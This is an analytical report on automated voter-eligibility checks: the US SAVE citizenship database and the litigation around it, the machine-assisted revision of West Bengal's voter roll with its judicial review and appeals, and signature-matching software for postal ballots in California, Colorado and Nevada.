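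If 22% of the flags were also false nationwide, the government's total would include about 6,300 citizens, but four jurisdictions are too few to be sure of that. The government's count may also include people who were never on a roll. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia, but most of them were applicants whose registrations were still pending, according to *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026). Even if a flag on a pending application is correct about citizenship, it doesn't show that the applicant is able to vote.

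A voter wrongly flagged by SAVE may also face a criminal investigation, even after an election office clears them. Broderick has said that USCIS refers people flagged by SAVE to the department for possible investigation, and The Washington Times counted more than 20,000 such referrals by March 2026.

SAVE does find people who should not be registered. Utah audited more than 2 million voter records in April 2026 and identified 27 noncitizens and 25 probable noncitizens. PolitiFact reported that in Florida, Polk County removed 69 confirmed noncitizens within a year, and Alachua County removed nine, three of whom had voted in the previous four years. Polk County's supervisor could not say how many voters SAVE had flagged in total or how many of them were citizens, so the 69 removals do not show how often SAVE's flags were correct.

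The Bipartisan Policy Center concludes that SAVE works well as a first screen but badly as the only check of citizenship, which fits the evidence. SAVE returns "U.S. citizen" for nearly everyone, and those results leave the office little to do. Jack Friedman, the study's lead author, said that the noncitizen results need careful vetting with additional information. At 180 flags per million voters, this vetting is much less work than Wisconsin's list of suspected movers would have required. Spending an hour on each of Texas's 2,724 flags would have taken less than two years of one person's working time, and the counties could have shared the work.

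In a separate report, the think tank proposes that Congress adapt a different system, which the Social Security Administration built in 2004 to verify new voters' Social Security numbers. It argues that election officials would trust this system more than SAVE and that it might be more accurate. But the system would presumably draw on the same Social Security files that cause so many of SAVE's mistakes, so it would need a way to get naturalization data.

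### What the 98% accuracy figure measures

USCIS has told Congress that SAVE's accuracy was 98% in 2025, down from 99% the year before, and it has lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The Washington Times, which reported the change, explains that the figure is the share of manual checks in which USCIS staff reach the right answer. Staff do these checks when someone claims to be a citizen and SAVE's records conflict with the claim.

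So the 98% figure applies to human review of difficult cases and can't be the accuracy of the automated search. A 2% error rate across the 60 million voters SAVE had checked by spring 2026 would mean 1.2 million mistakes, but SAVE had flagged only about 25,000 people by March.

It also isn't precision, the share of noncitizen findings that are right, because precision depends partly on how rare noncitizens are among the people checked. Suppose USCIS staff check 1,000 people by hand, of whom 20 are noncitizens, and correctly classify 98% of the citizens and 98% of the noncitizens. They identify nearly all of the noncitizens but also mislabel about 20 citizens, so only half of their noncitizen findings are right.

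The figure is also of little use to a county clerk assessing a name on a list from a bulk upload. The manual check appears to be the one that North Carolina's agreement requires the state to request, and if a state never requests it, no one at USCIS has looked at the case. USCIS attributed the decline partly to more complicated cases and to the loss of many experienced employees in the government's 2025 buyouts. The mistakes its staff make mostly involve people who became citizens through their parents or were born abroad as citizens, and who never obtained an official record. Their best evidence of citizenship may be a parent's papers kept at home.

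Supporters of SAVE consider 98% a good result. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which wants tighter checks, said she was "pretty happy with that for a government program." It may well be a good score for the manual checks, but a state deciding whether to suspend a voter needs to know what share of its own flags are correct. It can learn that only by following up each flag and recording the outcome.

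### The ban on systematic removals before an election

The National Voter Registration Act forbids states to "systematically" remove ineligible voters from the rolls within 90 days of a federal election. Before the November 2026 midterms, this period began on August 5. The ban does not cover removals for death, for a criminal conviction or at the voter's own request. A state removes voters systematically if, for example, it checks its roll against a database and cancels every flagged registration. States may still make individual inquiries, in which an official examines one voter's eligibility using information about that voter.

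The rule exists because a mistake made close to an election is hard to fix before the vote. Missouri took about two months to send out its corrected lists, and a Texas voter has 30 days to answer a letter that may have gone to an old address. In written testimony to Congress, Lakin called the rule a critical safeguard because some states had based aggressive removals on flawed data.

The Trump administration and Republican state officials argue that the ban should not cover noncitizens, because they were never properly registered. But a state doesn't know in advance which flagged voters are noncitizens. Under their interpretation, Boone County could have removed the 41 people who later dropped off its first list, along with the 33 who stayed on it.

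It is harder to say what counts as an individual inquiry. An official can enter one name into SAVE, read "not a citizen" and cancel the registration. This concerns a single voter but rests on the same evidence that a bulk upload would have produced. Repeating it for 97 names, one at a time, is a systematic removal done more slowly. The distinction protects voters only if an individual inquiry must include something besides the database result, such as the registration form, a license record or an answer from the voter. The word "individual" doesn't guarantee that by itself, and the question became important when SAVE reached the Supreme Court.

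### The court case and the midterms

In 2025, the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting group, and other plaintiffs sued over the new version of SAVE. On June 22, 2026, Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, blocked it. The judge found that pooling and disclosing so much personal information broke the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how federal agencies make decisions. The government had "knowingly trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens," Sooknanan wrote. The judge mentioned the danger to recently naturalized voters but based the ruling on privacy, so it didn't set any standard for how accurate a flag must be or who has to review it.

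An appeals court voted 2–1 not to suspend the ruling. The Department of Homeland Security's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to let SAVE operate during the appeal. The government argued that the ban made it harder to detect ineligible voters and that officials should at least be able to use SAVE for decisions about individual voters before the election.

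The Supreme Court agreed on September 25, 39 days before the election. The majority wrote that the judge's order prevented the government from using SAVE for "individualized inquiries, which are permitted under federal law" during the 90 days, and so made it harder for the government to help states run the midterms. The three liberal justices dissented. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm SAVE might do in the meantime, such as leading states to cancel the registrations of recently naturalized citizens or make them prove their citizenship before voting.

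The majority was right that the law allows an official to investigate a single voter in October, but Jackson also had a point about the evidence the official would use. A naturalized citizen with an outdated Social Security file gets the same false flag whether the state submits one name or 18 million, and has less time to find the right document so close to an election.

The order had little immediate effect on the rolls because it came during the 90-day period, when states already could not use SAVE for systematic removals. Five weeks before the election, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the search for noncitizens had not led to purges large enough to make a real difference to the midterms. Stella writes that before the election the administration also tried, largely without success, to get states to throw out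 thousands of ballots, and that courts rejected its attacks on how states run elections.

In December 2026, Democracy Docket, the news site that published Stella's article, reported that the Supreme Court was also set to hear a Republican case on the 90-day rule, seeking to allow removals shortly before an election. If the court narrows the rule, states could act on bulk SAVE results in the last weeks of a campaign, leaving less time to correct them than Missouri needed.

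## The revision of West Bengal's voter roll, 2025–2026

In June 2025 the Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, announced a Special Intensive Revision, a fresh registration of voters. It started with the state of Bihar and later extended the revision to most of the country. Officials go from house to house with a form for every voter. The Commission then removes people who are dead, absent, registered twice or unable to prove that they qualify. It argued that migration, unreported deaths and illegal immigration had made the old rolls unreliable. By October 2026 the revision had removed more than 130 million names, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI's Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls*.

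West Bengal, which borders Bangladesh, had 76.6 million voters when its revision began in November 2025, a few months before a state election. Software flagged 13.1 million of them. Registration officers, then judges, then appeal tribunals examined the cases, so the state had far more human review than Texas or Missouri. But judges had to decide most cases in about two minutes each, and the great majority of people who appealed are still waiting for a decision.

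### Linking voters to the 2002 roll

The Commission started from the roll produced by West Bengal's last intensive revision, in 2002. Voters who could find themselves, a parent or a grandparent on it did not have to produce documents. The Commission called this link "mapping," and Gyanesh Kumar, the chief election commissioner, said it would shift the burden of proof from citizens to the database. About 3.2 million voters on the draft roll of December 16, 2025, had no such link and had to bring documents to a hearing.

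The Commission also checked the links that everyone else had reported, using software that applied fixed rules to pairs of records. The Commission published no manual, but The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, worked out the steps from internal records, interviews and the app that local officials used. The 2002 roll was on paper, mostly in Bengali. The Commission had it digitised, and a program converted the text into English letters. Local officials typed in the new forms, including the name of the relative through whom each voter claimed a link. The software then compared that name with the one on the old roll.

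A flag could appear because the computer misread a character, the conversion program chose an unusual spelling, or an official mistyped a name. A senior official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the quality of the digitisation and that it might be 95% accurate or 60%.

Even when every step worked, the spelling could differ. Xalxo is a common surname among the Oraon people, who live near the border with Jharkhand. Suppose the 2002 roll lists the father of a voter named Xalxo in Bengali script. The conversion program goes by sound and writes the surname as Khalkho, but the voter's form has the family's own English spelling, Xalxo. Turning Xalxo into Khalkho takes four changes, replacing each x with a k and adding an h after it. The software reports that the father's name doesn't match, although both records are correct and refer to the same man.

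A looser threshold would only partly solve this, because software that ignored four changes in a five-letter name would also match many unrelated people. Some variants differ even more, such as Chattopadhyay and Chatterjee, which are two forms of one surname, or Mohammed and its common abbreviation, Md. A list of equivalent names would resolve most of these cases, as would a local official who knows the family.

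The other rules were meant to detect implausible families. In December 2025, the state election office released counts for each rule, which the public broadcaster's News On AIR reported in *Massive Irregularities Found in 2002 West Bengal Voter List During SIR* (2025).

| Reason for the flag | Voters |
|---|---|
| Father's name wrong or mismatched | 8,501,486 |
| More than six children recorded | 2,421,133 |
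| Gender recorded wrongly | 1,346,918 |
| Parent less than 15 years older | 1,195,230 |
| Parent more than 50 years older | 877,736 |
| Grandparent less than 40 years older | 329,152 |

These figures add up to 14.7 million, more than the number of people flagged, presumably because some voters were flagged under several rules. The limits also varied. The Reporters' Collective found that software in use that month flagged voters whose listed parent was more than 45, not 50, years older than them.

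The family rules were meant to catch people with no right to vote, who could avoid showing documents by claiming a stranger on the 2002 roll as a parent. A person with 20 supposed children would be a sign of this. But the rules also flagged families that were merely unusual. Some men do become fathers after 50. If grandchildren counted toward the limit of six, a woman with three children who each had three grown children would have 12 descendants linked to her. The most common flag by far, the father's name, was also the one most exposed to errors in spelling and conversion.

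The number of flagged voters kept changing, from 13.1 million in mid-December to 9.5 million on January 2. The Supreme Court of India put it at about 13.6 million in its January 19 order in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026). The Commission was adjusting the software while officials were working through its flags, and it published no explanation of how it had resolved the cases that disappeared. In Madhya Pradesh, the same software flagged 23.5 million people, or 41% of the voters, a share so large that most of the flags must reflect differences in record-keeping.

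### The face-matching tool

The AI tool was separate from the rest of this process, though news reports sometimes describe all of it as AI. On November 18, 2025, a senior official announced that the Commission would use AI in West Bengal to compare the faces in voters' photographs and find people registered in more than one place, according to Rediff's *Poll panel to 'verify' Bengal voters with AI help* (2025). The Commission did so because complaints about misused photographs had risen, according to ThePrint's *EC to use AI tools to detect fake, deceased voters during SIR* (2025). A face match can suggest that two entries belong to one person, but it does not check how a voter's father spelled his name in 2002, so it cannot have produced the 13.1 million flags.

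The Commission does not seem to have published how many faces the tool matched after the announcement, how many matches were wrong or whether anyone lost a registration because of it. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Commission already had a program that used machine learning to compare names, ages, addresses and photographs. On November 24 the Commission told the Supreme Court that this program's results were "variable" and that many suspected duplicates had turned out not to be duplicates. The Reporters' Collective found that the Commission switched the program back on eight days later, without the home visits and hearings that its own manual required. Lists of suspected duplicates appeared on local officials' phones, and the officials marked each entry "verified" or "uncollectable" as they saw fit. It is unclear whether this program was the tool announced on November 18.

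Anyone who did lose a registration through face matching probably got less review than a voter whose father's name was misspelled. The Commission removed duplicates together with dead and absent voters, and those removals never went before the judges. Supreme Court Observer reports that there was no appeal against them, and that officials told people who objected to reapply as new voters.

### Registration officers and "application of mind"

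Under Indian law, only a constituency's registration officer can change its roll. Politicians from the Trinamool Congress, the party then governing West Bengal, went to the Supreme Court and argued that these officers could not consider so many cases in the time available. The Commission replied that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that officers signed each one "after application of mind." In Indian law, "application of mind" means that an official has actually considered the facts of a case before acting, which is close to meaningful review.

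An officer in Kolkata and another in Nadia district told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. At that rate, one person working an eight-hour day would have six or seven seconds for each notice, and four people sharing the work would have less than half a minute. A senior official in the state election office said that an officer would open the Commission's software, see how many notices it had generated for an area and give the command to print them. The official said that whether this amounted to application of mind was "a question of degree, I suppose."

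Booth-level officers, who each look after the voters of one polling place and often know them, were best able to spot false flags. One said that half the people summoned there could have stayed at home if the Commission had let booth officers choose which notices to deliver. Senior Commission officials told the press that booth officers could settle small errors themselves. The Reporters' Collective found that this was not happening, and district officials were still asking for written guidance on how to resolve a discrepancy. Another booth officer had delivered a notice for every flag, even where two names differed by a syllable, saying "I will not risk it." This was sensible for the officer, who might have to answer for dropping a flag on an ineligible voter but would not get into trouble for delivering an unnecessary notice.

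A notice summoned the voter to a hearing with documents but did not itself remove anyone from the roll. Notices signed in haste therefore made voters travel and left the substantive review to the hearings. By January 24, three weeks before the final roll was due, the Commission had prepared more than 15 million notices and delivered 9.5 million, and about 3 million people had attended hearings.

The Supreme Court's order of January 19 made the hearings fairer but did not reduce their number. Officials had to display the names of flagged voters in village and ward offices and give them ten more days to submit documents. Voters could send a representative, including a party worker, and the official who took their papers could certify receipt.

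### Six million cases for the judges

The revision stalled in February. The Commission said the state government had not supplied enough officers of the required rank, and the state disagreed. Supreme Court Observer's *SC turns to Calcutta HC for adjudication of LD claims* describes a hearing at which a lawyer for the petitioners alleged that the Commission's observers were sending back large numbers of files that registration officers had already cleared. Justice Joymalya Bagchi pointed out that the officers the Commission had brought in knew little Bengali, a serious problem when so many cases depended on Bengali names.

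On February 20 the Supreme Court of India cited a "trust deficit" between the state and the Commission and, with the agreement of both, gave the undecided cases to judges. It expected the judges to finish within a week or ten days. The roll the Commission published on February 28 listed 6,006,675 voters as "under adjudication," according to The Wire's *In Bengal, SIR-Affected Voters Are Concentrated in Muslim-Majority...* (2026). These people could not vote unless a judge cleared them, so delay now counted against them, as it had against voters in Missouri.

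The first 250 judges would have needed 80 days, the chief justice of the Calcutta High Court calculated, so the Supreme Court allowed more junior judges and others from Odisha and Jharkhand. In the end about 700 took part, according to The Pioneer's *SC directs ECI to increase strength of West Bengal SIR tribunals*. By the end of March they were deciding 175,000 to 200,000 cases a day, as the Supreme Court heard in a session covered by Verdictum's *Apex Court Sets Up 19 Appellate Tribunals*. For an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes, that gives

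175,000 / 700 = 250 cases per judge, or 1.9 minutes each

200,000 / 700 ≈ 286 cases per judge, or 1.7 minutes each

The judges worked weekends and holidays, and probably worked more than eight hours on some days. A 12-hour day would allow between 2.5 and 2.9 minutes per case. If only 500 of the judges were working at a time, an eight-hour day would allow less than a minute and a half. The judges had decided just over 1 million cases by March 10 and 4.74 million by March 31. That averages roughly 178,000 a day between those dates, which supports the daily figures.

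In those two minutes, a judge had to open the file, compare the voter's documents with the old roll, reach a decision and enter a reason. Justice Bagchi said in April that for someone going through 1,000 documents a day, "70% accuracy may be excellent," according to The Week's *Supreme Court questions ECI's SIR framework, flags inconsistencies in Bengal voter revision*. An error rate of 30% across 6 million cases would mean 1.8 million wrong decisions. Bagchi was making a point about workload, and nobody had measured the judges' actual accuracy.

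The judges found 2,716,393 people ineligible, about 45% of those under adjudication. *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026) reports that the Commission's lawyer put the share at 47% in April and used it to defend the process. A rejection rate that high shows that the remaining cases were not all trivial. But the count also includes anyone rejected for lacking the right document or because a judge misread a case in two minutes. The judges also saw only the cases left after millions of others had been cleared. The 2.7 million people they rejected were about one in five of the 13.6 million flagged in January, so even if the judges were right every time, roughly four flags in five did not lead them to an ineligible voter.

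The judges had the legal skill and authority that meaningful review requires, and they were independent of both the Commission and the state, but they didn't have enough time. It is also unclear whether voters learned why they had lost. The judges' software had a field for reasons, and in April the Supreme Court ordered that anyone who appealed should receive them. But *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals* (Jain, 2026) reports that in October a group of removed voters told the court they had received neither a notice nor a reasoned order.

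### Appeals after the election

The Supreme Court ordered an appeals system on March 10, and the Commission set up 19 tribunals, led by retired chief justices and senior judges of the High Courts. Removed voters had 15 days to appeal. For West Bengal's April election, the court refused to let people vote while their appeals were pending, though it ordered the Commission to add anyone who had won before a cut-off date. Justice Bagchi said that people left off the roll for this election were not "deprived forever," because a tribunal could still restore them, but anyone restored after the cut-off could not vote in April.

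By August 7, the tribunals had decided 82,782 of 3,810,620 appeals, or 2.2%. Chatterjee's *West Bengal SIR* reports the figures from an official reply to a member of parliament. The voter ended up on the roll in 75,443 of the decided appeals, or 91%, and off it in the other 7,339.

The tribunals were slow partly because they took more care. Over the first 150 days they averaged about 29 decisions each per day.

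| Stage | Reviewers | Cases per day | Time per case in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | One registration officer and a few deputies | 4,000–5,000 | 6–7 seconds for one person, under 30 seconds for four |
| First decision | About 700 judges | 175,000–200,000 | Just under 2 minutes |
| Appeal | 19 tribunals | About 552 | About 16 minutes |

The last figure is rough because it includes weekends and the weeks before the tribunals were fully at work. The tribunals probably spent less time on each case than it suggests, but they still had several times as long per case as the judges whose decisions they were reviewing.

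### Why 91% is not the error rate

The 91% covers only the appeals that the tribunals had decided, about one in 46. Those cases weren't a random sample, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all removals that were wrong. In Murshidabad, the district with the most appeals, the tribunals had decided 595 out of 748,216 by September. If the early cases were the easiest or the best documented, later ones will succeed less often. People who didn't appeal might also have won less often, since some may have known that they would lose.

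The figure also combines appeals from removed voters who wanted to return to the roll with appeals from officials who wanted to remove someone a judge had accepted. As The Wire points out, the official count records only whether the voter ended up on the roll, so "inclusion" can mean that a removed voter won or that an official's challenge failed. If, for example, 60,000 of the decided appeals were challenges by officials and all of them failed, removed voters would have won only 15,443 of the other 22,782 appeals, or 68%.

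In November, Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer for the petitioners, told the Supreme Court that about 93% of decided appeals against removal had ended in inclusion. If that figure is right, the mixture of appeals makes little difference, but the cases decided first may still not be representative. The 75,443 inclusions by August would be only 2.8% of everyone the judges had removed, even if all of them were wrongly removed voters. The true error rate is unknown, but the results so far give good reason to worry about the remaining removals, since the tribunals are unlikely to have started with nearly all of the judges' mistakes by chance.

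Reports also differ on how many removed voters had appealed. Chatterjee's article attributed all 3.8 million appeals to removed voters. At a hearing on August 25, lawyers for the petitioners said that only about 700,000 of the appeals came from them. The Wire calculated from that figure that about three-quarters of the people removed by judges had never appealed. The court told the Commission to settle the matter.

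In an affidavit filed in September, the Commission counted 2,221,118 appeals by voters who had been left off the roll and 1,610,311 against voters who were on it. Roy's *SIR did not affect electoral results* gives the full breakdown. These are the best figures available because they are sworn counts by category and add up to the total of 3,831,429. They also reverse The Wire's conclusion. If each of the 2,221,118 appeals came from a different person whom the judges had removed, about 82% of those removed appealed and about 495,000 did not.

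Removed voters who didn't appeal could also lose their welfare benefits. The state government decided to keep paying those who had appealed, at least until the tribunals ruled. A senior official told the newspaper *The Telegraph* that the others would not receive benefits under any government scheme.

The 1.6 million challenges explain part of the backlog. Roy reports in *West Bengal SIR appeals against voter inclusions filed by State CEO's office* that officers of the state's Chief Electoral Officer filed them, and that the Commission said nobody had consulted it. The challenged voters had convinced a judge, were on the roll and could vote in April. For months, their cases competed for the tribunals' time with those of people who could not vote.

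### Religion and district

Constituencies with large minority populations had a much higher share of voters under adjudication. The Wire found that, at the end of February, the share averaged 21% in the 41 constituencies where minorities make up more than half the population and about 4% in the 160 where they make up less than a fifth. The correlation between a constituency's Muslim share and its share of voters under adjudication was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

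That comparison is between places, and its pattern may not hold for individuals. But The Wire later examined the names of the 2.7 million people the judges had removed and classified 70% of them as Muslim, compared with about 24% of the state's voters. By those figures, a Muslim voter was seven to eight times as likely as a non-Muslim voter to be removed by the judges. Surnames are an imperfect guide to religion, as they are to race in the Wisconsin study, but ordinary classification errors are very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

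Other parts of the revision affected other groups. Removals of dead, absent and duplicate voters were more common in constituencies with few Muslims. In 13 constituencies where the Matua, a Hindu community, are numerous, 11% of voters had no link to the 2002 roll, more than twice the state average. In Malda and Murshidabad, which have Muslim majorities and border Bangladesh, relatively few voters lacked a link, but the software then flagged a great many of the links that voters had found.

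The rules may explain some of this. The names Mohammed and Sheikh have common short forms that fail a strict comparison, and a limit on the number of descendants flags large families. The Commission has cited illegal immigration as a reason for the revision, and if there were more ineligible voters near the border, correct flags would be more common there too. Comparing how often flags prove false in each district would help distinguish between these explanations. The tribunals' decisions could be used for this, but there were only 595 in Murshidabad.

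### The Commission's case and the court's reasons

Derek O'Brien, a Trinamool member of parliament, asked the Supreme Court to cancel the April results in 31 constituencies and hold new elections once the tribunals had finished. The Commission answered that Indian law allows a challenge to a result only through an election petition, and that faults in the roll are not grounds for a challenge. It also accused O'Brien of adding together every kind of removal, including dead, absent and duplicate voters. It said the judges had removed fewer people than Trinamool's losing margin in seats such as Dinhata and Bally. It listed 21 other seats that Trinamool had won even though the removals exceeded its margin.

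This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the removals decided the election. Where more people were removed than the margin of victory, we know only that the removals could have changed the result, since nobody knows how those people would have voted. But this answer doesn't help the Commission show that the removals were accurate, because anyone wrongly removed lost a vote, whether or not the seat was close.

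The Supreme Court criticized the flags more than once but let the process continue. On February 16 it declined to hear a challenge to the Commission's whole category of "logical discrepancies," citing the limits of the procedure the petitioner had used (Bawa, 2026, *Supreme Court Dismisses Plea Challenging 'Logical Discrepancy' Category*). In April, Justice Bagchi noted that the Commission had used no such category in Bihar. Bagchi also said that the Commission had promised that people on the 2002 roll would not need documents, and was now rejecting voters because of that roll. But Bagchi added that courts step in to help elections take place, not to stop them. The court relied on the tribunals to correct mistakes but refused to set them a deadline because it did not want to put undue pressure on judges.

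Cancelling the flags in February would have left the state without an agreed roll weeks before an election and kept any ineligible people on it. The court kept people whose cases were undecided off the roll. It could have made delay less harmful by letting them vote until a judge had ruled against them, or until their appeal had failed.

On May 27, the court upheld the Special Intensive Revision in Bihar. It held that the Commission may use a procedure different from the ordinary one and that the measures were not manifestly excessive. A voter already on the roll is presumed to be there validly, but evidence can rebut this. In September the Commission argued that the judgment also upheld the revision in West Bengal. On October 28 the court clarified that it had never ruled on whether the discrepancy flags are legal. The flags were not part of the Bihar case, and the court had allowed them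 in West Bengal only as an interim measure. Six months after the election, the legal basis for removing 2.7 million voters was still undecided.

### The order of November 23, 2026

By September the tribunals had decided 126,194 appeals. They had decided about 43,000 of these since early August, a little under 1,000 a day. At that pace, the appeals of removed voters alone would take about six years. According to Roy, the Supreme Court said in August that all the appeals should be finished before the 2029 parliamentary election. Four tribunal judges have resigned.

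On November 23 the court ruled that the tribunals must now hear appeals from removed voters first and may postpone challenges to people already on the roll, which the court said were not urgent, according to Roy in *West Bengal SIR*. Among the removed voters' appeals, those from the Kolkata Municipal Corporation area have priority because of upcoming local elections. The Commission must add tribunals, in consultation with the chief justice of the Calcutta High Court, and find more convenient premises for them.

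The new order helps removed voters because it stops 1.6 million less urgent cases from delaying theirs. But it came only two weeks before Kolkata's municipal elections, which were scheduled for December 7. At the September pace, the tribunals would decide about 13,500 appeals in those two weeks. Bhushan told the court that more than 200,000 people in the municipal area had been left off the roll and were waiting for a decision.

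## Signature checks on postal ballots: software that may accept but not reject

In West Bengal, software raised doubts about voters, and people had to clear those voters one by one. Many American counties that check signatures on postal ballots instead let software accept a signature without human review, but not reject one. If the software doesn't find a match, election staff compare the signatures themselves. They reject the ballot only if they also find a mismatch and the voter doesn't fix it in time.

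The rule prevents software from rejecting a ballot on its own. But the software's threshold for accepting a signature still determines how many voters depend on a clerk's ability to compare handwriting, and people review few of the signatures it accepts.

### From a signature to a score

Signature software uses machine learning to score each envelope. San Bernardino County, California, says its score is a percentage that depends on how similar the signatures are and how clear the image is. The county has set its threshold at 45%. Ballots at or above it go on to the count "without further review," and the rest go to trained staff.

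A score of 45% doesn't mean a 45% chance that the voter signed. A blurred image lowers the score without making forgery more likely, and since voters sign nearly all the envelopes themselves, even a signature with a low score is probably genuine. The scale also depends on the software, so a threshold of 45 in one county isn't necessarily stricter than a threshold of 40 in another.

The stored signatures matter as much as the threshold. Under Nevada's election statutes, the software compares the signature on the envelope with the one on the voter's application to register or preregister, while staff must check it against every signature on file. A 60-year-old who registered at 18 may therefore fail the software's check but pass when a clerk looks at a more recent signature. A spokesperson for Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, said the county has found that its machine accepts more envelopes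 when voters send in forms to update their signatures (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?*, 2024).

### What a stricter threshold costs

In an invented example, a county receives 100,000 envelopes. The voters themselves signed 99,900 of them, and somebody else, perhaps a spouse, signed the other 100. Staff recognize every wrong signature they see but also doubt 1% of the genuine ones.

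| Threshold | Wrong signatures the software accepts | Genuine signatures sent to staff | Genuine signatures staff doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Middle | 15 | 40,000 | 400 |
| High | 3 | 70,000 | 700 |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one stops 37 more ballots with the wrong signature. It also gives staff seven times as much work and leads them to doubt 600 more valid ballots. If half of those 600 voters reply to the county's letter in time, the other 300 lose their votes, about eight for each of the 37 ballots stopped.

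Other numbers would change the ratio, but a stricter threshold would still expose more genuine signatures to human error. The example also probably understates the staff's error rate, since people with seven times as many signatures to compare are likely to misjudge a larger share of them.

At the high threshold, the software flags 70,097 signatures and is right about 97 of them, a precision of about 0.14%. A flag therefore means little more than that the software couldn't determine whether the signature matched. A reviewer who treats it as evidence against the voter, a form of automation bias, will reject many valid ballots.

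### The rules in California, Colorado and Nevada

All three states let counties use software to accept signatures and require people to check the rest. Under Colorado's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a signature counts as verified if the software finds a match. If it doesn't, two election judges (election workers, not members of a court) from different parties compare the signatures together. If they disagree, the law treats the signatures as matching.

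In Nevada, at least two employees of the county clerk must believe there is a "reasonable question of fact" about the signature. They don't have to belong to different parties, and a third colleague who thinks the signatures match can't overrule them. The differences must be "multiple, significant and obvious," so a nickname, an initial or a slight dissimilarity isn't enough.

California sets the highest bar for rejecting a signature. California Legislature's *§ 3019*, the section of its elections code on postal ballots, presumes that the signature is the voter's. Officials may reject it only if two of them each find "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it differs in multiple, significant and obvious ways from every signature on file. If a person makes the first comparison, the two officials must be additional people, so three people have to doubt the signature. If software makes it, a mismatch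 goes straight to the two officials under the statute. But the California Secretary of State's *Petition Processing, Signature Verification, Ballot Processing, and Ballot Counting* regulations require a manual comparison under the ordinary procedure, so a third person may still have to check the signature first.

| | California | Colorado | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| May software accept alone? | Yes, by implication | Yes | Yes |
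| Who must agree on a mismatch | Two officials | Two election judges of different parties | At least two employees |
| Standard | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Accept if more likely than not the voter's | Reasonable question of fact |
| Required checks of the software | None in the signature rules | First 150 envelopes, then 5% of acceptances daily | Test before the election, then 1% of acceptances daily |
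| Time to fix a mismatch | 22 days after a regular statewide election | 8 days after the election | 6 days after the election |

The standards can lead to different results for the same signature. Suppose two reviewers each think there is a 60% chance that somebody else signed. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require them to accept a signature that is more likely than not the voter's. This one isn't, so the voter gets a letter. In California, a 40% chance that the voter signed leaves reasonable doubt that somebody else did, so the ballot counts. In Nevada, the result depends on how many differences the reviewers can point to and how obvious they are.

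California's regulations also list reasons a genuine signature can look wrong. The voter may be old or ill, may have signed in a hurry or on an uneven surface, or may have used a stylus for the stored signature. Reviewers must consider these explanations. They can't tell from a low score whether a shaky line comes from illness or forgery.

None of the three states sets the score at which software accepts a signature without a clerk looking at it. Each county chooses that score, although the law specifies what a clerk may count against a voter, down to a missing middle name.

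### Why only acceptance is automatic

The argument for the rule starts from how rare wrong signatures are. If nearly all envelopes are genuine, software that accepts only the clearest matches will seldom be wrong, while software that rejected every poor match would throw out thousands of valid ballots to stop a few bad ones. Wrongly rejecting a ballot also deprives a voter of their vote, whereas wrongly accepting one adds a single invalid vote to the total, which can happen only if somebody signed in another person's name.

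The rule also saves labor where human judgment adds least. If two signatures look alike to both the software and any clerk, having a clerk confirm the match takes time away from difficult cases.

But a wrongly accepted signature is harder to correct than a wrongly flagged one. The county can correct a false flag by writing to the voter. After it accepts a signature, staff open the envelope and separate the ballot from the voter's name, so nobody can find that ballot again. California law forbids officials to reject a ballot once they have opened its envelope. Human review usually matters most before an irreversible step, but here people review the flagged signatures, where a mistake can still be corrected, and the software accepts the others on its own.

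Reviewers see only the signatures the software flags, so they cannot notice if it starts accepting bad ones. If the threshold is too low, they just have fewer signatures to check. San Bernardino County writes that its software "does not determine whether a signature is valid or invalid."

That is true of the signatures it flags. For those above the threshold, nobody else decides, so in practice the software does.

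### Clark County's machine in court

PolitiFact reported that in 2020 Clark County was the only county in Nevada that used a machine to verify signatures. The machine, an Agilis ballot sorter, scored each signature out of 100, and the county had lowered the passing score to 40. A critical column in the Las Vegas Review-Journal quoted a county spokesman as saying tests had shown that 40 "would accept all the signatures that are obvious matches." The columnist also asked whether the setting let bad signatures through, but the spokesman didn't answer by the deadline. His explanation addresses only the risk of failing to accept genuine signatures, since a threshold of zero would also accept all the obvious matches.

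Even at 40, the machine accepted only about 30% of signatures and left the rest to people, according to Gigafact's *Did Clark County, Nevada use a defective signature-matching computer system*. At least three workers had to reject a signature before the county treated it as a mismatch.

The Trump campaign, the Nevada Republican Party and a voter named Fred Kraus sued to stop the county from using the machine, arguing that the low setting made the county more likely to count fraudulent ballots. Judge James Wilson ruled against them on November 2, the day before the election. He found no evidence of "any fraudulent ballot being validated or any valid ballot invalidated" because of the machine, as quoted in the DNC and Nevada State Democratic Party's *Motion to Intervene as Defendants* (2020), from a later case. The plaintiffs also hadn't cited any law that required the county to turn the machine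 off, according to the *Response to Emergency Motion* (2020), which their opponents filed on appeal.

On election day, the Nevada Supreme Court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Stay* (2020) left the ruling in force. The court's *Order Dismissing Appeal* followed later that month, after the plaintiffs reported a pending settlement. A second case challenged the presidential result in Nevada, where Joe Biden had won by 33,596 votes. The judge noted that larger places, including Cook County, Illinois, used the same machine, and that nobody in the case had complained about it around the June primary. The Nevada Supreme Court's *Order Affirming District Court* (2020) ended that challenge in December.

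The plaintiffs lost because they had no evidence, not because the court found the machine accurate. Evidence would have been hard to get, since a wrongly accepted ballot looks like any other once it leaves its envelope. Officials testified that the machine had tested well and that the county rejected ballots at about the same rate as the rest of the state. But a rejection rate measures how many signatures people doubted, not how many bad ones the software accepted.

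### What a daily sample can catch

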